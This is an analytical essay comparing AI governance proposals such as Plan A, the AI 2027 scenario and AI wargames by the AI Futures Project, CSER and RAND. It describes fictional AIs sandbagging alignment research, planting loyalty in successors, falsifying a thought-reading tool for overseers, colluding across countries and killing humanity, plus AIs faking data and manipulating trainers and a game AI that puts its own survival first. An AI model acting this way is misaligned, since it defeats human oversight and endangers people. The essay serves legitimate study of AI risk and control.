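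Most of the extra capability in Plan A is therefore supposed to come from more computers instead of better algorithms. Inspectors can guard a building full of chips but can't easily stop an idea from spreading. Plan A doesn't try to keep most ideas secret. Under what it calls total research transparency, developers publish their training methods, network designs and alignment techniques. They keep model weights secret, and 80,000 Hours reported that data centres serving customers would remain private.

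The AI Futures Project hopes that if AI research is transparent, outsiders will notice dangerous practices and companies will have less reason to race for discoveries their competitors can copy. Giving a model secret loyalties would also be harder. But a covert project could read the research too. The co-author estimates that it could use about 38% of total progress under full transparency, compared with 7% if researchers worked in near-complete isolation.

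The first figure assumes that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress. About 67% of the algorithmic part leaks, along with 10% of the part embodied in model weights:

$$0.5\times 0.67+0.5\times 0.10\approx 0.385.$$

(The post calls the 67% the share that developers protect, but the total makes sense only if it is the share that leaks.) In return, the public would get an estimated 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions, compared with none under isolation. These are personal estimates, but they show how much secrecy the plan gives up.

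### If the deal breaks down

Plan A allows developers to build far more computing power during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use the added computing power to race even faster than before. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes ensuring that neither side can keep the new computers.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, neither country could easily defend its computers, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them. The two governments might also hold kill switches for each other's data centres. Each would keep a smaller, agreed stock of computers elsewhere, so that the balance of power afterwards resembled the one before the deal.

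This is close to Karnofsky's suggestion about chips that outsiders can switch off. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, knew the earlier proposal because he gave Karnofsky detailed comments on a draft of the essay that introduced IAIA. But in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls the arrangement a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a more recent proposal from 2025 in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Karnofsky's influence on this part of Plan A is possible but undocumented.

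Cheating is the other main danger. The co-author cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. One reader asked why such a project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence when an open race would have got there about a year after the pause began. A member of the team replied that the covert project would have roughly 500,000 top-end chips, while the world would have the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of those would be used for AI research, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert one.

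The co-author still estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to. A colleague estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. This is why the AI Futures Project rejects an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, and argues that if an agreement probably won't last, people should make as much progress on safety as possible while it does.

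The co-author gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% after ten years of a crude slowdown, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% assumes that the deal lasts. If the deal has a 50% chance of lasting, and a failed deal leaves the world no better or worse off than no slowdown, the chance of a great future is $0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.20$, or about 58%. The chance after a failed deal might be higher than 20% if researchers had already learned a lot, or lower if the new computers survived.

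### Who decides what is dangerous?

Plan A has no equivalent of IAIA. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others allow. When governments disagree about a training method, they bargain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene in which the leaders threaten and yell at each other until the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agrees to a ban if America adopts it too. Countries ban methods that most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

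The critic objects that this only lets powerful countries exert force with better information. This is a serious weakness, since clear evidence about a training method doesn't settle whether it is too dangerous to use. But the two governments raise the main limit on capability together, so either can presumably refuse to go further, and a deadlock would at least favour caution. Disputes about particular methods are harder, because a developer may already be using the method while the governments argue.

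IAIA doesn't fully solve this problem either. Karnofsky imagined it having enough legitimacy that governments would usually accept its judgement, but he didn't explain how it could earn that standing with two rival powers. Plan A's co-author distrusts a single regulator for a different reason. It would have to either know everyone's secrets without leaking them or make crude rules because it knew too little.

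National regulators could be overwhelmed as well. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a training dataset that was supposed to make its model more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the model has also become more intelligent, but no standard benchmark shows it. Meanwhile, American regulators are dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that harms fish. A dangerous improvement could then spread before anyone agreed that it was dangerous.

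*Total research transparency would be nice* is more sympathetic. The post, from Planned Obsolescence, a blog that Cotra started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, presents Plan A as an old and simple kind of arms control, in which each country gets time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners. It also emphasises that people could learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. That might be valuable even if governments adopted only part of the plan.

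### Other objections

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. thezvi, who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive soon, agrees that anyone who doesn't expect it should oppose the plan, so the dispute is about AI's future capabilities rather than treaties.

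Others accept the danger but doubt that the plan is politically feasible. The software entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially because America could easily attack them. Another reader asked why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, as in Aschenbrenner's project. Nationalisation would be a simple promise for a presidential candidate, and a government that expected superintelligence might not want to leave it in private hands. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes American domestic governance as an especially uncertain part of the scenario and outside its main expertise.

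Some critics fear that the deal would strengthen China too much. Readers discussing an analysis by the research organisation Forethought took this objection seriously and asked whether governments could design an agreement that preserved the existing balance of power. The deal is attractive to China because it would enforce parity with the United States, but an American president would have to defend that parity at home.

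*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* recounts that several people compared chip tracking to an Orwellian surveillance state. The comparison seems exaggerated as long as dangerous AI requires huge data centres, since inspectors would mostly be watching a few companies. It would become more reasonable if ordinary laboratories could train such models. The AI Futures Project wants to finish the work before then, partly because stopping those laboratories might require authoritarian measures. However, its own transparency rules could bring that time closer by making better algorithms public.

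Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also commented in detail on Karnofsky's 2022 draft, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

One supporter of a shutdown suggested making it last by dismantling the factories and equipment that produce advanced chips. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he pointed out that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive if everyone else had dismantled theirs. The same stock gives a country little advantage when everyone else has millions.

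Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then concluded that this reflected how hard the problem is, called it a good plan, and asked for more work on it, particularly from people determined to build general AI.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Members | Powers | Access to AI projects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA (2022) | Unspecified; anything from a nonprofit to a treaty agency | Monitors, advises and perhaps regulates | By permission, or by law if it has legal powers | Reputation first, government force as a last resort |
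| MAGIC (2023) | States that sign the agreement | Develops advanced AI | Runs the only permitted project | Members ban other advanced AI development |
| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | The US government and American companies, with democratic allies | Develops superintelligence | Controls its own project | American power and incentives for other countries |
| Halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limits training and bans dangerous research | Tracks chips and verifies their use | National laws backed by international verification |
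| Plan A (2026) | The United States and China, then other countries | Governments regulate their own companies and bargain over common limits | Mutual audits and published research | Bargaining, and the loss of new computers if the deal fails |

Some of the institutions such a scheme needs now exist. Britain's AISI tests models before release, and OpenAI has agreements with outside assessors. In the United States, the think tank IFP has proposed that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would test monitoring equipment and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, while two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would set up research programmes. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without another country's cooperation.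 Plan A's audits require China's consent, but these methods could give the United States some warning of a secret project even without an agreement.

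## Scenarios written as a sequence of decisions

A safety plan can advise a company to stop using any model it has good reason to distrust. Anyone who writes that advice into a scenario has to decide who stops using the model, what they know at the time, what else they could do and what happens afterwards. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the leading company distrusts a model that also runs its computer security, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Both problems make the advice harder to follow, and a list of measures would probably leave them out.

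Karnofsky's 2022 nearcasts rarely show Magma or IAIA facing a choice in a particular month with particular evidence. He instead gave them goals for each phase and tools for reaching them. He came closest to such a choice with the lab head who could soon build a virtual scientist but couldn't yet align it. He set out the options in that case without picking one.

Goals stay useful in more futures than choices tied to specific dates. But Magma's goals of staying ahead of careless rivals and not deploying a dangerous system can conflict, and a story has to show which one Magma would put first.

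### Karnofsky's stories of 2023

Karnofsky moved towards narrative the next year with his Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, which keeps the nearcasting assumption and describes a world that prepares very little. Companies start with modest products such as customer service AIs, which sometimes give customers false or dangerous advice. The companies train this behaviour away, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.

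Later, AI systems do much of the research on AI. Some fake data to make their algorithms look better, steal money through security holes, or manipulate the people who train them. The companies respond with more of the same training, and incidents become less frequent. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Fewer incidents could mean that the systems have become honest, or just better at judging when they will get caught.

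In the story, two colleagues at an AI company argue. One wants to show that the risk is low before building a model ten times as big. When the other refuses, the first suggests asking the government to regulate everybody, protecting the company's code from foreign spies, and at least spending more on safety research. The other rejects each idea for much the same reason, that a less cautious company or another country would get ahead. Their argument illustrates the conflict between action risk and inaction risk, but neither colleague estimates how large either risk is.

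Karnofsky gave no dates and didn't name the companies. Many versions of the argument in his story take place at different times, so there is no single moment when somebody could have chosen differently. He wrote the story to help readers picture the danger, and warned that because it was so specific, its details were very unlikely to match the future. In a companion piece that year, "Success without dignity", he described how people might avoid an AI takeover largely by luck.

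### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

In August 2021, before any of these texts appeared, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a precursor to AI 2027. It describes AI progress one year at a time, so the writer has to start each year from where the previous one ended and can't skip from the present to a finished transformative system.

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and left. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce a promised sequel to his 2021 scenario, so AI 2027's link to that scenario is documented. The main evidence linking it to the nearcasts is Lifland's 2022 work on Magma.

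Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the earlier scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. Over a year before ChatGPT, it predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs, and gains from giving models more computation when they answer. These successes are impressive, but judging the accuracy of the whole scenario would also require a similar list of its failures.

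### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Lifland described the work to Daniel Filan (2026) in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lifland wrote most of the first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around mid-2024. Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

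AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The scenario also has separate forecasts of computing power, AI goals, security and the speed of progress. When Filan asked whether the story simply illustrated these forecasts, Lifland said that this varied. His team finished most of the computing forecast early and put its figures into the story. For the AIs' goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one that seemed most likely. But they did much of the work on timelines after they had a draft, and they changed little because moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

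### OpenBrain and its models

The main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its domestic rivals by three to nine months. It wants to automate AI research so that it can move faster than those rivals and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Each of its models helps build the next.

| Model | When it appears | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with unaided humans | Alignment in the story | What happens to it |
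|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 times | Often tells researchers what they want to hear | OpenBrain releases it in 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned | OpenBrain keeps it secret, and China steals it in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times at first, 10 times by June | Misaligned but not plotting | OpenBrain uses it internally and releases a cheaper version in July |
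| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Plotting against the company | OpenBrain is still using it after evidence against it emerges, and a committee votes on whether to continue |

In March, OpenBrain decides to let Agent-3 reason in internal numerical states, which AI 2027 calls neuralese, instead of text. This decision has large consequences later in the scenario. A word fragment carries about 17 bits of information, and an internal state may carry over 1,000 times as much. The model becomes more capable, but researchers can no longer simply read what it is thinking. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful.

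OpenBrain follows the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so it has to check that Agent-3 is aligned before using it to align the next model. The check is inconclusive. Researchers catch Agent-3 lying less often as its training continues, so it has become either more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain goes ahead anyway, arguing that its methods seem to work and that the doubters should have to prove their case.

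Agent-4 learns to succeed at difficult tasks and treats most other rules as annoying constraints. It doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design the next model. It plans to make that model loyal to itself, and it secretly does worse work on any alignment research that might expose the plan.

### The vote of October 2027

By then OpenBrain's researchers have three reasons to distrust Agent-4:

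- Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their work on some alignment tasks, which would make sense if the model had been using some of its ability to sabotage them.
- Probes of its internal activity show that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work has nothing to do with them. The probes also raise false alarms.
- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods would probably fail to remove or detect such plotting. This doesn't show that Agent-4 is plotting.

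Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide what to do. The safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent model. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government attacks the Chinese project or quickly negotiates a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

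The story then splits into two branches. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would be enough to switch branches.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the committee a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool works in every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. China offers large concessions for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. Both countries then hand more and more of their armies and economies to AIs. In 2029 the two countries' misaligned AIs agree to build a joint successor, which they present as a peace treaty. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

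In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had hidden what it learned about how to interpret AI models. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it can't plot much without researchers seeing the plot in its reasoning. By studying that reasoning and trying many training methods, the researchers produce an aligned successor in January 2028.

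In the story, OpenBrain gives up a lot of research speed for readable reasoning. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times by October, but Safer-1 manages only 20 times, a loss of a factor of 3.5. Hobbhahn had called it foolish to give up readable reasoning for a factor of less than two. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but OpenBrain's loss is considerably larger than the one he had in mind.

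### The choice as action risk and inaction risk

The action risk is that Agent-4 really is plotting and takes control if OpenBrain keeps using it. The inaction risk is that DeepCent takes the lead and its AI causes the catastrophe instead. The people who want to continue point out that nobody has proved the action risk, but the committee doesn't need proof to justify slowing down.

Suppose a member of the committee believes that continuing will end in catastrophe if Agent-4 is plotting, and that slowing down removes this danger. Let $p$ be the chance that it is plotting. Let $r_0$ be the chance that a rival's AI causes a catastrophe if OpenBrain keeps its lead, and $r_1$ the chance if it doesn't. Slowing down is then the safer choice when

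$$p>\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

With invented values of 5% for $r_0$ and 20% for $r_1$, the member should vote to slow down if $p$ is above about 16%. Three suggestive pieces of evidence could easily justify a $p$ that high. But if losing the lead would raise the rival's risk to 80%, $p$ would have to exceed 79%. So two members who agree about Agent-4 could still vote differently because they disagree about the risk from China.

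The calculation leaves out what the committee learns by waiting. In the slowdown ending, a few weeks of investigation turn ambiguous evidence into proof. A short delay is therefore more valuable than it looks beforehand, especially when the company could speed up again if it found nothing.

The inaction risk is real in the story. OpenBrain loses its lead by December 2027, and China's leaders, afraid of falling behind, settle for an alignment method that doesn't work. The American government rescues OpenBrain by forcing five trailing American companies to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Magma had no comparable way to gain time on its own.

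Racing doesn't remove this risk either. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, and in the race ending it conspires with its American counterpart. Those who vote to continue fear that China will control the future, but in this scenario China can't control its own AI. This depends on the assumption that alignment is difficult enough for a hurried developer to fail.

Even the better ending leaves a serious danger. Safer-4 is vastly smarter than any human, and AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments meant to show it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time and don't get it. The AI turns out to be aligned, but it answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, some of whom have fantasised about taking over the world. Karnofsky had left the danger posed by the people who control AI to his third phase, but here it arises while the company is still unsure whether the AI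 is obedient.

### What AI 2027 keeps from the nearcast

Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined a single leading American developer, as Karnofsky had, and began with methods that companies already used. OpenBrain trains its models to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to succeed at a growing range of games, programming problems and research tasks. Cotra had described almost the same training sequence for Alex. AI 2027 also suggests that Agent-3 may be "playing the training game", and defines the phrase nearly as Cotra did in 2022. This is good evidence that her article influenced the scenario, but it doesn't show that Karnofsky's did.

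OpenBrain is far less cautious than Magma. It hides its best models from the public and from Britain's AISI. It had promised to let AISI test models before deployment, but it decides that use inside the company doesn't count as deployment. In Karnofsky's scenario the developer and the monitoring agency trusted each other, whereas here AISI doesn't know that the models exist.

AI 2027 also describes changes outside OpenBrain. China centralises its AI research, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and 10% of Americans come to consider an AI a close friend. The theft of Agent-2 affects how long OpenBrain can delay. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind at the time of the vote, which is below Karnofsky's lower limit of six months. But at Agent-4's speed, two months would contain more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the lead could still be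 enormous in technical terms.

Karnofsky had simplified the problem to one large decision about a very powerful system. AI 2027 adds the smaller decisions that come before it, which leave the committee with few good options by October. By then, OpenBrain has given up readable reasoning, let Agent-3 help align Agent-4, and put Agent-4 in charge of security. The decision in March to give up readable reasoning arguably mattered as much as the committee's vote in October, although nobody in the story treats it as a choice between safety and disaster.

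The vote also takes place only because Agent-4 happens to be caught. In a note, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught it. In that case there would be no memo and no committee, and advice about how to respond to evidence of misalignment would be useless.

### Objections to the form

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, though a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. If ten independent details each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be 11%. AI 2027 has hundreds of details, including the month in which each model appears and the number of copies of it.

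Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely. He told Filan that the authors tried to choose what seemed most likely on the main questions, such as misalignment and the government's role, and then filled in the rest. He recalled giving their specific guess about the AIs' goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They made specific guesses because a concrete story gives other people something definite to disagree with. They also invited critics to write their own versions and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

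This is a good defence of writing such a story, but it doesn't help a reader who can't tell the main claims from the filler. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less certain after 2026. In the story, AI takes a year to go from matching a good research engineer to surpassing everyone at everything, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A committee with five years would face a very different decision from the one in the story.

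Always choosing the most likely event would also produce a bad forecast. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is $1-0.97^{30}$, or about 60%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contains too few strange events, though he recognised that critics could easily have attacked any particular one.

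Readers may also mistake one path for the forecast. In July 2026, Axios described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes", which leaves out the ending in which humans survive. The summary is understandable, since the report's authors consider the race ending more likely. Lifland said they included the other ending partly to avoid seeming more confident of disaster than they were.

The title "AI 2027" causes a similar problem. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even if the event will probably happen after it. The note is clear, but readers who know only the title won't see it.

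Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say the slowdown ending of AI 2027 isn't a recommendation. They say they disagree with many of the choices in both branches, although they think slowing down is better than racing. In the scenario's notes, they also deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that the events they describe don't happen. Whatever they intend, an official who reads the story might become more afraid of misaligned AI, or more determined to beat China.

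The slowdown ending was harder to write. Lifland said the writers spent some time looking for a version in which people could survive even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the necessary politics seem realistic. The attempt showed them that their hopeful ending depended on solving alignment quickly, which they might not have learned from writing a list of recommendations. Their failure is weaker evidence that no realistic version exists, since other writers might have found one. The AI Futures Project itself later wrote one in Plan A, where the delay lasts ten years.

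AI 2027 includes dated predictions so that people can check years later who was right. This works well for some of them, such as the prediction that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. It works less well for the committee vote in the story, because a different outcome in 2027 wouldn't show whether the committee had made a mistake.

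They have also corrected the scenario in public. In July 2025 they reported that changes to their forecast had moved its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back by 1.5 years. That December they replaced a graph after finding a mistake in how they produced the original curve. Neither correction changed the story or its dates.

By early 2026 several American companies seemed to be competing for the lead, which made OpenBrain's dominance look less realistic. The AI Futures Project responded to this objection with another story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong domestic competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. A committee in that position would have half as long to investigate its model before a rival caught up, and it would have to worry about two American companies as well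 as China.

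## Tabletop exercises and wargames

Kokotajlo and his co-authors decided how every member of the committee in AI 2027 voted. In a tabletop exercise, players make such decisions instead, each choosing what a company, a government or an AI system does on each turn. Designers of AI games also call these exercises wargames, even when they don't involve a war.

The organisers first hand out roles and tell the players the starting date, what the best AI systems can do, and who has them. Some players may know things that others don't, such as an AI's real goals. During each turn, which can represent weeks or months, the players negotiate and announce their actions. A referee, usually called a facilitator or game master, then decides which actions succeeded and moves the date forward. At the end, the players normally discuss what they did and what they would change.

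### A turn of the AI Futures Project's game

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, its exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins at the April 2027 point in the AI 2027 story. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights and runs its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

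The organisation chose this date as the last point in its story that it considers anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments probably won't intervene in a major way before somebody automates research engineering, and it doesn't expect any company's security to keep China out by then. After that, governments will consider extreme moves, so the designers stop forecasting and let the players choose.

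In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler described playing the AI in one of these games. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a president, the president's chief of staff, and a single representative of the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

These accounts are enough to reconstruct a first turn, though the human characters' moves here are invented. The facilitator describes April 2027, and the AI player rolls dice to find out what the AI values. Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The company's chief executive, who can't see the AI's values, has the model work on designing its successor. The president wants to punish China for the theft and find out whether the company can be trusted with its model. The AI isn't yet capable enough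 to survive without the company, so Adler's best move is probably to be helpful. After half an hour, the facilitator announces the results and moves on to the summer, when the AI is more capable because the game follows the pace of progress in AI 2027.

Adler pointed out that he isn't a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably make better plans. A human win in a game is therefore weak evidence that people could defeat a real superintelligence. An AI win is somewhat more informative, as long as the facilitator didn't let implausible plans succeed.

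The AI Futures Project says it has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

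The AI is also misaligned in some games and follows human intentions in others. Dice partly determine which, so these outcomes are weak evidence of how hard alignment is. The wars and the inattentive governments depend much more on players' choices.

### Opponents who choose for themselves

Karnofsky could assume that Magma was careful and that IAIA trusted it. A game designer can tell one player to be careful, but the other players don't have to respond the way that player's plan requires.

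One participant played two variants of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American government was competent and alarmed about AI, and the humans paused AI development and won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was competent and alarmed, while American companies and everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

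The participant attributed this to what each country could offer. As in Plan A, China is losing the race and has reason to take almost any deal America proposes. If China proposes a pause, it has nothing to offer an American government that doesn't worry about takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively. The game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time.

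Each variant was played only once, so different players might have reversed the results. But a planner can check the argument about bargaining power without running any games, so it doesn't depend on how many were played.

The players also ran into complications that an author could easily miss. When missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, Taiwan became more important, because each month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the remaining computing power. During a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's instructions. The company's safety tests did not detect the AI's power-seeking because they were designed to catch blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided anyway.

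### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is an older game about the same race. According to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI. Its five versions include an online role-play game and an educational board game.

In one version, the players represent the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each player has scores for attributes including military strength, influence and money. Each turn, players assign talent to research and take two further actions, and the game master narrates the consequences. A player can win by safely developing a transformative technology, or by holding a three-point lead over everyone else on one score for a full turn.

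Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. Technology companies in the games generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The designers also concluded that AI would cause many problems, such as misinformation, well before it became extremely powerful.

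The racing and deception in these games are almost the opposite of the trust between Magma and IAIA. But if a player can win by getting far enough ahead, we should expect some racing whatever the players believe about real companies. The deception may have the same cause, since a company that reassures its government is less likely to be slowed down.

Players' objectives can greatly affect how a wargame turns out. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear war. The researchers ran each version only a few times and couldn't say for certain what caused the change. People might also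 respond differently from AI models. Still, the designers of Intelligence Rising would have a stronger case if companies also raced in versions that gave no reward for being ahead.

### Workshops on a three-year timeline

Other organisers have used games to help people plan their own work. In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote AI 2027's timelines forecast, published advice for people who expected artificial general intelligence within three years. He had led several small workshops, played in several wargames and helped to run one. He drew on ideas from about 50 workshop participants but said the thoughts were mostly his own.

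He imagined that by the end of 2027, AI could do 95% of the remote work that people did in 2022. In his story, the US government realises in late 2026 that AI will determine which countries are powerful, and it takes control of the AI companies to the point of nearly nationalising them. From 2027, AI agents do most of the companies' work, and human leaders mainly decide what the agents work on. Giving safety research 25% of the computing power instead of 0.1% might then make a large difference.

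Jurkovic thought humanity still lacked several things it needed to survive this. The companies had no sensible plan for handing research over to AI agents, and their security could not keep out a hostile state. Governments had no way to get through the international tension AI would cause, and no plan for nationalisation. If they took over the project too late, or dismissed the safety experts when they did, it could go badly wrong.

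Jurkovic deliberately left the AI safety community off his list of important players because he didn't think outsiders without money or connections would have much leverage. The AI Futures Project included it as a player in Adler's game. A designer who agreed with Jurkovic might have left it out, which would have changed who could warn the president.

His post didn't report the games separately, so it is better evidence of what people took away from them than of what happened in them. In February 2026 he moved his median date to the end of 2029 and said his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. Most of the missing preparations would matter just as much on the later date.

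### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest series of these exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours.

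In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. By the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The players make new recommendations and review their earlier ones, while notetakers record what they argued about and what they wished they had.

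RAND writes China's and the AI's moves in advance instead of assigning players to those roles. The players can disagree with one another, but no opponent reacts to what they do. In this respect, the exercise is closer to a written nearcast than to the AI Futures Project's game.

The players' answers depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Because they couldn't do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, though many noted that private companies employed most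 of the people who could do this.

RAND ran another scenario, Cyber Surprise, six times in 2025. In it, China has an AI that rapidly repairs security holes, and American spies are losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan, and the players don't know whether China ordered them or lost control of its AI. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They feared that waiting would give a rival a lasting lead, a concern that resembles Karnofsky's inaction risk. But if the AI had escaped, they would have been attacking the country whose help they most needed.

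RAND has since covered many other crises. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that starts when somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. The *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond.

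RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts describes 26 games that focused mainly on economic disruption. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, since faster AI adoption could cause more unrest at home and slower adoption could mean falling behind.

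RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control also covers 26 games. Both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some of the games may be the same, and adding the totals would probably overstate how many games RAND has run.

Governments have organised exercises too. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day AI scenario exercise that the think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office held in spring 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business, and worked partly in breakout groups with their own facilitators.

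### How much the referee decides

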